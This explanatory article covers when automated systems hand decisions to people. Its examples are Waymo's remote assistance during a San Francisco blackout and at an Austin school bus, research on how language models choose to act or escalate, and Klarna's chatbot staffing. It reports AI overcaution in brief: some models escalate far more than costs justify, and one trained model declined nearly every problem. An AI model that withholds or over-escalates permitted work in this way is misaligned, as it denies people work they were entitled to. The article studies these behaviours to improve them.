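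The city reported considerably worse disruption. According to a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car manually, and first responders moved at least two. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

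Both accounts could be accurate. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove on would count in both Waymo's total of signals crossed and the city's total of stalled cars. The city's figure of 1,500 may also include several stalls by the same car, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. To judge the disruption, the city would need to know how long each car blocked traffic. City supervisors asked for this at the hearing, but Waymo declined to tell them.

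Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have paused service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company couldn't help so many cars at once.

The cars' default of waiting in place also contributed. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection to the remote agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, by Waymo's account, the agents were still answering but too slowly, and many cars waited where they had stopped. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, had raised this problem before the outage. His paper *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where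 a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. Level 4 requires a car to reach a safe state without help, and a dark intersection is not a safe place to wait when an ambulance is approaching.

### How a queue forms in five minutes

Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so these figures are assumptions. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. In this example, a power cut raises demand to 300 requests a minute for five minutes, and agents answer requests in the order they arrive.

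| Minutes since the power cut | Requests received | Requests answered | Still waiting | Wait for a request arriving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 140 | 160 | 1 min 9 s |
| 2 | 600 | 280 | 320 | 2 min 17 s |
| 3 | 900 | 420 | 480 | 3 min 26 s |
| 4 | 1,200 | 560 | 640 | 4 min 34 s |
| 5 | 1,500 | 700 | 800 | 5 min 43 s |

The last car to send a request waits almost six minutes before an agent looks at its question. Agents are working as fast as before, but the queue grows by 160 every minute because requests arrive faster than 70 people can answer them. The queue takes time to clear after the spike ends, and longer if ordinary requests keep arriving. With 70 of those a minute, agents could reduce the backlog by only 70 a minute and would need more than eleven minutes to clear it.

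The result depends heavily on the assumption that each answer takes 30 seconds. If each took 10 seconds, the same agents could handle 420 requests a minute and no queue would form. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all 70 agents can work on the San Francisco requests, but they have different certifications and also serve Waymo's other cities.

In practice, a queue can also generate more requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, and a blocked car may also request help. Agents who answer strictly in order could spend their time on cars that can't move until the one in front does. Smith suspects that companies have poor systems for ranking and reassigning requests when demand exceeds capacity, which would make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would. He was speculating, before Waymo confirmed that a backlog had formed.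 Agents may also take longer to answer, because the intersection will have changed after six minutes and they have to judge its current state.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo plans how many remote assistants it needs from request rates by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage. This works well as long as cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a removal van on one street and confusing traffic cones across town, because the total number of requests then stays fairly steady.

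If 3,000 cars together sent an average of 70 requests a minute, the 70 agents would be busy half the time. If each car's chance of needing help were also independent of the others', the number of requests per minute would have a standard deviation of about 8 and would nearly always fall between 45 and 95. The agents' limit of 140 is more than eight standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would practically never push requests past it. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that the company had twice the staff it needed.

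During a power cut, the cars' problems are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars reach dark traffic signals within minutes and send the same request, so years of ordinary records are little help in predicting the peak. Handling 300 requests a minute at 30 seconds each would take 150 agents, more than half of whom would be idle on a normal day. If one of Waymo's centres fails, another takes over its work, but this protects against a loss of agents, not a surge in requests.

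A company can reduce demand instead. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. This only helps if the company acts quickly, because cars already on the road keep sending requests.

Waymo's main change after the blackout was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark signals with less hesitation. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was already adapting them to a larger fleet. If the software was usually right about dark signals, the change prevents many needless escalations when agents are busiest. Waymo also told the city that it had set up a system to rank problems by priority and had given its hotline staff more training.

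The outage information helps only with outages. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when the cars could encounter damaged roads and many other things they don't recognize. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity to respond to a large event.

### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Some Waymo cars had previously stopped for a bus and then set off again too early, according to Waymo's filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had calculated that the cars were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished installing a correction in all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025.

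A different sort of mistake occurred on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate companies, set out the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 in the morning, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

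Three other cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its agents a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it, but there were no collisions.

### A question with two parts

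The prompt combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct if either part is false. An agent might have answered "No" because they thought the bus was a city bus, or because they recognized a school bus but believed its lights were off, and the reply doesn't show which. The prompt also didn't mention the stop arms, which are a clearer sign than lights that go on and off. An agent who was asked whether a stop arm was out might have looked for one.

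The NTSB hasn't reported what the agent saw, how long they looked, or why they answered "No". A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so the agent could have missed it in a brief look. The cars that passed between the Waymo and the bus may have blocked the camera's view, and the agent may have seen other drivers ignoring the bus and assumed this was allowed. These explanations are conjecture, as is any claim that better wording would have prevented the mistake.

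Network delay is a less likely explanation. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even a picture half a second old should have shown them. The agent was also in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines is irrelevant here.

Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, and its letter describes a car that refuses a suggested path if current conditions make it unsafe. The Austin agent supplied a fact instead of a path. The car could use its sensors to confirm that the road ahead was clear and pass the bus without a collision, but it would still be breaking the law. The car had stopped before it contacted an agent, which suggests that the software had some evidence of active signals. The agent's answer apparently outweighed that evidence.

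The car was right to escalate, but the operator gave the wrong answer. Designers can prepare for such errors by comparing the consequences of each possible wrong answer. Here, a mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left, while a mistaken "No" could have put the car in the path of a child crossing the road. Because the second error is so much worse, the car could ask about the lights and the stop arm separately, let the operator choose "can't tell", and stay where it is unless two operators agree that it may go.

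Remote agents are more clearly useful for work the software can't do. On 23 January, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road.

 

According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child the car hit reported minor injuries.

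### What investigators have found since

The NTSB's findings on Austin are still preliminary. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the investigation is expected to take 12 to 14 months. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the final report could take up to 24 months and points out that companies don't have to follow the board's recommendations.

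In November 2026 NHTSA, the regulator, opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 correction to Waymo's cars was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article gives no figure for how many involved a remote agent, so the Austin mistake could be rare or common. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but citations are an incomplete measure. Koopman notes that cameras on Austin's buses catch offenders, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

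Waymo told CBS News that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, have had no collisions in these incidents, and perform better around buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as people. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without a published count of encounters and violations.

### Seven companies answer a senator

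Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and also argued that it reveals little, since the software resolves most requests by itself. That would be a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that a human agent answered.

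Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and have since fallen to about 6%. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures show that the kinds of problem have changed but not that the cars need less help. Waymo also declined to provide its internal rules or to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none.

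The report discusses network delay at length. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Markey had also asked how long a car's request waits before a person begins to handle it. That question was closer to what went wrong in San Francisco, but the report does not compare the answers.

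The companies all say in their defence that their cars can drive safely without remote help and will ignore dangerous advice. Aurora makes the most specific commitment, writing in its letter that if nobody responds to one of its driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the claim about dangerous advice. The incident disproves any claim that cars always reject such advice, but one incident can't show how often they follow it. An engineer who wants to count the remote agent as a safeguard would need to know that frequency and the chance that no agent is free.

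### Rules since the incidents

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. The industry has a voluntary best-practice document from 2023, and Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it complied with the document. California sets training requirements for remote staff, and Zoox says it meets them.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and began work on a bill covering where agents work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a separate bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would create standard procedures for when driverless cars encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026). Mullin's bill addresses the kind of obstruction that delayed the San Francisco ambulance. Markey's proposed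 limit on network delay would have made little difference to either incident, but a limit on how long a car may block a traffic lane while it waits for an answer would have applied directly to the blackout.

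## Eight language models choosing whether to act or escalate

The manager in the refund example had to weigh missed escalations against needless ones when choosing a threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju express this tradeoff as a formula, then test how eight language models choose whether to act or escalate.

### The threshold rule

If the chatbot passes a case to a person, the shop pays for her labour. If it acts by itself, the shop pays nothing when the chatbot is right and the full cost of the error when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the chatbot is right. Acting then costs (1 − p) × error cost on average, and escalating is cheaper when

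labour cost < (1 − p) × error cost

which rearranges to

p < 1 − labour cost / error cost

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Suppose a human service agent's time costs $5 a case and a wrong decision costs $20, a cost ratio of 4. The threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the chatbot has a 70% chance of being right, acting costs $6 on average, which is more than the $5 for escalating, so it should escalate. At 80%, acting costs $4 on average, so it should act.

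At these prices, the manager was wrong to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85. Avoiding 30 errors saved $600, but the 190 extra escalations cost $950. The change would save money only if a wrong decision cost more than about $32.

The rule assumes that the chatbot's estimate of p is right on average. A chatbot that overestimates p by 10 points estimates 80% for a case it has a 70% chance of getting right, so it handles the case itself. It escalates only when the true probability is below 65%.

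If 1,000 cases are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the chatbot wrongly keeps the 200 between 65% and 75% and makes about 60 errors on them, which cost $1,200. Escalating all 200 would have cost $1,000, so the bias wastes $200. Underestimating by 10 points wastes the same amount, because staff check cases the chatbot would mostly have got right, but overestimating also leaves about 60 customers with a wrong answer. A 20-point overestimate would waste $800, because it affects twice as many cases and doubles the average loss on each one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

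A shop may need more than one threshold. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assigns separate costs to false alarms and misses, so the threshold depends on which answer the system is about to give. If wrongly refusing a refund costs $50 in lost business and wrongly paying one costs $20, the chatbot should need 90% confidence to refuse but only 75% to pay.

### When the person is slow or wrong

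DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the person who receives an escalation always decides correctly and that waiting for the decision carries no penalty. In their experiment, the first assumption is true by definition because they count a prediction as right if it matches what people decided. In practice, the person can be wrong, for example when a service agent misreads a courier's record.

Dropping both assumptions takes a little more arithmetic, which is not in their paper. Let e be the person's error rate and d the cost of the delay. Escalating now costs labour + d + e × error cost, and the threshold becomes

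threshold = 1 − e − (labour cost + d) / error cost

With a labour cost of 1, an error cost of 4, an error rate of 0.1 and a delay cost of 0.2, the threshold is 1 − 0.1 − 1.2/4, or 60%. The person's mistakes lower it by 10 points from the earlier 75%, and the delay lowers it by another 5. The chatbot should now keep the case it had a 70% chance of getting right.

The delay cost varies with how busy the staff are. If it rises to 1, the threshold drops to 40%, and the chatbot keeps some cases it will probably get wrong. The formula still gives the lowest-cost choice at that moment, but a shop this busy needs more staff.

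The value of e should be the person's error rate on the cases the system escalates, which may be much higher than her average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a small model that passes work to a larger one. In a test on 257 short programming tasks, the larger model solved 80.9% overall but only 54 of the 97 (about 56%) that the smaller model had failed. A person may not share a model's weaknesses as much as another model does, though a claim with contradictory evidence is hard for anyone.

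The error rate, e, can also rise with the number of escalations. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and start approving without much thought, and finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. In the formula, raising e from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold by another 10 points.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Researchers studied this choice long before language models existed. Shaikh cites C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide. Declining more cases reduces errors among those it decides but leaves more for someone else.

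Later researchers also accounted for the person who receives the case. In an approach called learning to defer, they train a system to make predictions and to choose which cases go to an expert, often at the same time. Two early papers are *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag. If a shop's staff judge damage claims well but often get customs rules wrong, a system trained this way can learn to pass on the damage claims and keep more of the customs questions.

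This training needs records of how the experts performed. A company that rents a general-purpose language model usually hasn't trained the model on its staff's decisions, so the model's tendency to escalate comes from training someone else did for other purposes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out to measure that tendency.

### The experiment

The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The four main datasets record what people did. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

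Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case, explained its reasoning in a sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person.

Most prompts also included an accuracy signal, such as "lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700." The figures came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. The signal let the researchers compare how often a language model escalated at different levels of stated accuracy, without relying on the language model's own confidence. They sampled 250 cases per condition, or 50 when a language model used extended reasoning.

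All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it crossed 50%, which they call the implicit threshold. The table's last column uses the original formula in reverse to calculate the cost ratio that would justify each threshold.

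| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A model with a high threshold escalates more. The paper's introduction states this backwards, but its formula and results are clear. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when a prediction is certain to be right.

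None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say how bad a wrong action or an unnecessary escalation would be. But the differences matter when a company changes models. At a stated accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, so switching from mini to nano could send staff many more cases even if the company's policy stayed the same. Model size didn't predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily.

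The single figures don't show some irregular behaviour. Several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, which a straight line can't capture. A company should therefore test a model near the accuracy levels it expects.

Training may explain some of the differences. *TIAR* (2026) examines a training scheme that scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Developers who use this scheme set a threshold of 50%, perhaps unintentionally. Nobody has shown that the thresholds in the table came from this kind of training.

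### Estimating accuracy without the signal

The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and measured how often each model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of the time both without a signal and with a signal of 85%, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Mixtral 8x7B's estimates averaged 97%, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B also had one of the highest thresholds, so a model can be overconfident and still escalate often.

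GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy are close on average across tasks but far off in some conditions. Its average estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 in one toxicity condition. With an implicit threshold of 53%, the first error would make it escalate until its true accuracy reached 91%, and the second would make it act whenever its true accuracy was above 26%.

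The method measures confidence indirectly, since no model stated a probability. A model might escalate more without the signal because the prompt contains less information, and the method would count this as lower confidence.

Studies also find overconfidence when agents estimate their probability of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. At a cost ratio of 4, an agent that estimates 77% should act, but if its true probability of success is 22%, acting costs on average 3.12 times as much as the person's labour.

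Such figures can still be useful for ranking cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' confidence scores consistently exceed their success rates but still help separate likely successes from likely failures. A shop could check a few hundred past cases, find that the chatbot is right 75% of the time when it reports 92% confidence, and set the threshold at 92%. The shop would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of cases changed.

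The estimate can also come from a second model. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), this model predicts whether a language model has classified a piece of online content correctly, and a cost rule determines whether a human moderator should review it. The experiments set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. By the formula above, a review is then worthwhile only when the classification has less than about a 36% chance of being correct.

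### Stating the costs in the prompt

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They restored the accuracy signal and counted a choice as correct if it matched the 75% threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
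| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without costs are a weak baseline, since a model that has no cost figures can match a 75% threshold only by luck. The two rows that state the costs make a fairer comparison, and between them more reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini was wrong in about one case in eight, on a calculation that needs one subtraction and one multiplication.

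Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer has worked badly in question-answering tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) raised the stated penalty from 1 to 100 for 11 frontier models, and they still almost never declined to answer. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns none, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how models turn confidence into action. Models kept answering under high penalties even when their own stated confidence favoured declining, and explicitly telling them to use that confidence made almost no difference. Results improved when the researchers applied the decision rule to the stated confidence afterwards. A company can do the same by asking the model for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary code.

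Some newer, more capable models do better than those in the eight-model experiment. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1,248 written medical cases. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then worked out which cost ratio best explained the recommendations.

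When the prompt didn't specify how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral, the implied ratio varied widely between models and with the amount of reasoning. When the prompt did specify the ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning, while Claude Fable 5 shifted in the right direction but by less than specified. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed.

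The models may have responded better here because sending a patient to hospital is a useful answer, whereas training often treats "I don't know" as unhelpful. The tests also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got their best results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B (training it further) on examples. Each example showed how to multiply the error rate (100% minus the accuracy from the signal) by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. With an accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4, for instance, the result is 30% × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate.

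The fine-tuned model made the right choice 100% of the time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of training.

Without the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps but invented an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over six cost ratios from 2 to 50, and it overstates how well the model did when the exact accuracy figure mattered. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any invented figure from 75% to 85% leads the model to escalate. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact figure matters, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

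The model had therefore learned to use an accuracy figure that someone supplied, but not to estimate its own. This is somewhat useful because the procedure carried over to a new subject and to new ways of describing the costs, though a short program could do the same calculation. A chatbot handling the late claim for a cracked coffee machine has no decision tree to supply its accuracy on such claims, and the fine-tuning did not teach the model to estimate it.

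Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models to apply a cost rule to their own probability estimates. Before training, when asked for a short answer, the models contradicted their stated probabilities in between a quarter and a half of their decisions. After training that included written-out calculations, three models did so in fewer than 2% of cases on problems with familiar wording. A second kind of training taught models to notice when the prompt left out a cost they needed. The researchers note that their measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy", so the probabilities could still be wrong.

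Training with rewards and penalties alone can produce a much cruder result. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a low penalty for wrong answers, the model kept answering nearly every problem. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it declined at least 99% of the problems, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The model didn't learn to separate the problems it could solve from those it couldn't under either penalty.

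### Escalating in the middle of a task

In the eight-model experiment, each model chose whether to act or escalate at the end, after making its prediction. An agent working through a long task could escalate at any step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the agent's confidence at each step should estimate whether the whole task will succeed. Several next steps may be reasonable, so it is often unclear whether the current one is "correct".

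Stopping early saves work, but continuing gives the agent more evidence about whether it will succeed. Shaikh calculates this tradeoff for a simulated 40-step task. When each step takes little work, the agent should hand over only if its chance of success falls below a threshold that stays between 2% and 8% for most of the task, then jumps to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. When each step takes ten times as much work, the agent should hand over almost immediately. A fixed 75% threshold would therefore be a poor rule for an agent whose steps take little work.

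In the programming test, the smaller model's confidence was barely better than chance at the start of a task and became more informative as it went on. Even so, a system that could escalate partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computing than one that finished every attempt before deciding whether to escalate. The recipient was always another model, which can start immediately and does not tire.

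Agents often fail to notice that they need a person's help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from database tasks and let models ask a simulated person for them. With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the tasks within three attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 86.0%. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 39.3% and 17.3%, and results on software engineering tasks were even worse. GPT-5.4 asked about fewer than a quarter of the missing details. Each task had several gaps and a model had to resolve all of them, so missing a single question could fail the whole task.

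A late handoff can also burden the recipient with the earlier agent's mistakes. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) passed partly finished tasks from a cheaper model to a stronger one. With the two Claude models it tested, handing over the full history cost more and solved fewer tasks than having the stronger model start over. Passing on less of the history improved the results. A human operator would read the history differently, but could also lose time following an agent's wrong theory about a missing parcel.

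### Sharing one person's attention

The threshold rule treats each case separately, but several agents may need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that can search for missing information, ask about it, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

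The paper proves that no method of ranking the agents one at a time is always optimal, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Its own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the method cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system can estimate how likely each search is to succeed, but neither assumption is reliable in a real office.

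Extra review capacity has diminishing returns even if reviewers never tire. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, under its assumptions, each increase in the review budget saves no more than the one before, because the system sends reviewers the most valuable cases first.

A system can also save people time by sending them only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Using up to 3,408 conference submissions, they found that human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as human judgements on every aspect.

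A person adds more on aspects where the AI gives nearly every paper the same score but reviewers see real differences. The aspects with the largest disagreements were not necessarily the most useful to send, because software can correct a consistent error. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, for example, software can subtract two points. However, the researchers used a language model to extract the "human" judgements from finished reviews, whose writers had considered the whole paper. A reviewer who saw only three aspects might judge them differently.

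## Klarna and the transfer of customers from chatbot to staff

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made a chatbot the first point of contact for customer service in early 2024. Its chief executive later said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service. The company's own figures don't clearly show whether chatbots can replace service staff, though people often cite Klarna as proof either way.

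### Klarna's first claims

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and handling two-thirds of its customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's own account, *Klarna*, reports that in its first month the chatbot had 2.3 million conversations and scored about as well as human agents on customer satisfaction. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the chatbot to improve profit by $40 million that year.

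The figure of 700 is hard to reconcile with the others. If 700 people split the 2.3 million conversations, each would handle about 3,300, with just under three minutes for each conversation in a 160-hour month. If every conversation had saved 11 minutes of one person's work, the chatbot would have done the work of about 2,600 people. Klarna may have allowed for staff who handle several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included time spent waiting. Some of the 2.3 million conversations may also have been transferred to staff, but OpenAI's list doesn't give the number of transfers.

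Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it accurately recited Klarna's documentation and quickly passed him to a person. He described it "basically as a filter to get to customer support", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). A chatbot like this could take part in a large share of conversations while people still handled most of the difficult ones.

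Klarna meanwhile let its workforce shrink. In its half-year results for 2024, it said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected more reductions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. In December it said it had hired nobody for a year.

### What changed in May 2025

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given cost too much weight in organizing customer service, which resulted in "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want". The interview appears in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

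The change was smaller than many readers assumed. Klarna was already paying for a few thousand human agents through outside contractors. The new scheme, which would let people work from home and choose their hours, had two agents at the time. Siemiatkowski hoped it would eventually replace the contractors. In a revised version of the interview, Bloomberg Tax's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), his admission covered only cost-cutting in customer service. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) concluded that the company was not retreating.

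Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was harsher, telling Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. Klarna had claimed in its first-quarter 2025 results that satisfaction had not dropped after the chatbot's launch, and in the third quarter it rated the chatbot on a par with human agents.

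Both could be right, because an average score can hide a decline in hard chats. In a hypothetical example, 80 of every 100 chats are simple and 20 are hard. By answering at once, the chatbot raises the average score for simple chats from 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for hard ones falls from 4.0 to 3.2. The overall average is 4.24 before and after. Klarna would need to publish scores by type of problem to answer Leggett's criticism.

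### Klarna's service costs since then

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose, and Klarna (2026) reported another increase in the second quarter of 2026.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $50 million | $58 million |
| Same quarter a year earlier | $42 million | $51 million |
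| Increase in this cost | 19% | 14% |
| Increase in revenue | 26% | 27% |
| Increase in active customers | 32% | 8% |

The saving could still be real despite these increases, because it is measured against an estimate of what Klarna would have spent without the chatbot. Compared with a year earlier, the cost per active customer was about 10% lower in the third quarter of 2025 and about 5% higher in the second quarter of 2026, though by then the average customer was also using Klarna more. The accounts combine customer service with other operations, so outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from the chatbot or from human agents.

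Klarna's total headcount is an even weaker guide. It fell by 49% between 2022 and the end of 2025, which Klarna (2026) presented as a result of AI. But the company also outsourced more of its operations during those years, and contractors' staff would not normally appear in its headcount. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, and equates the chatbot's work to that of 800 agents.

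Klarna has since used a similar name for a product separate from its customer service chatbot. The "Klarna AI-assistant", announced in November 2026 in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, shops and makes bookings for customers.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

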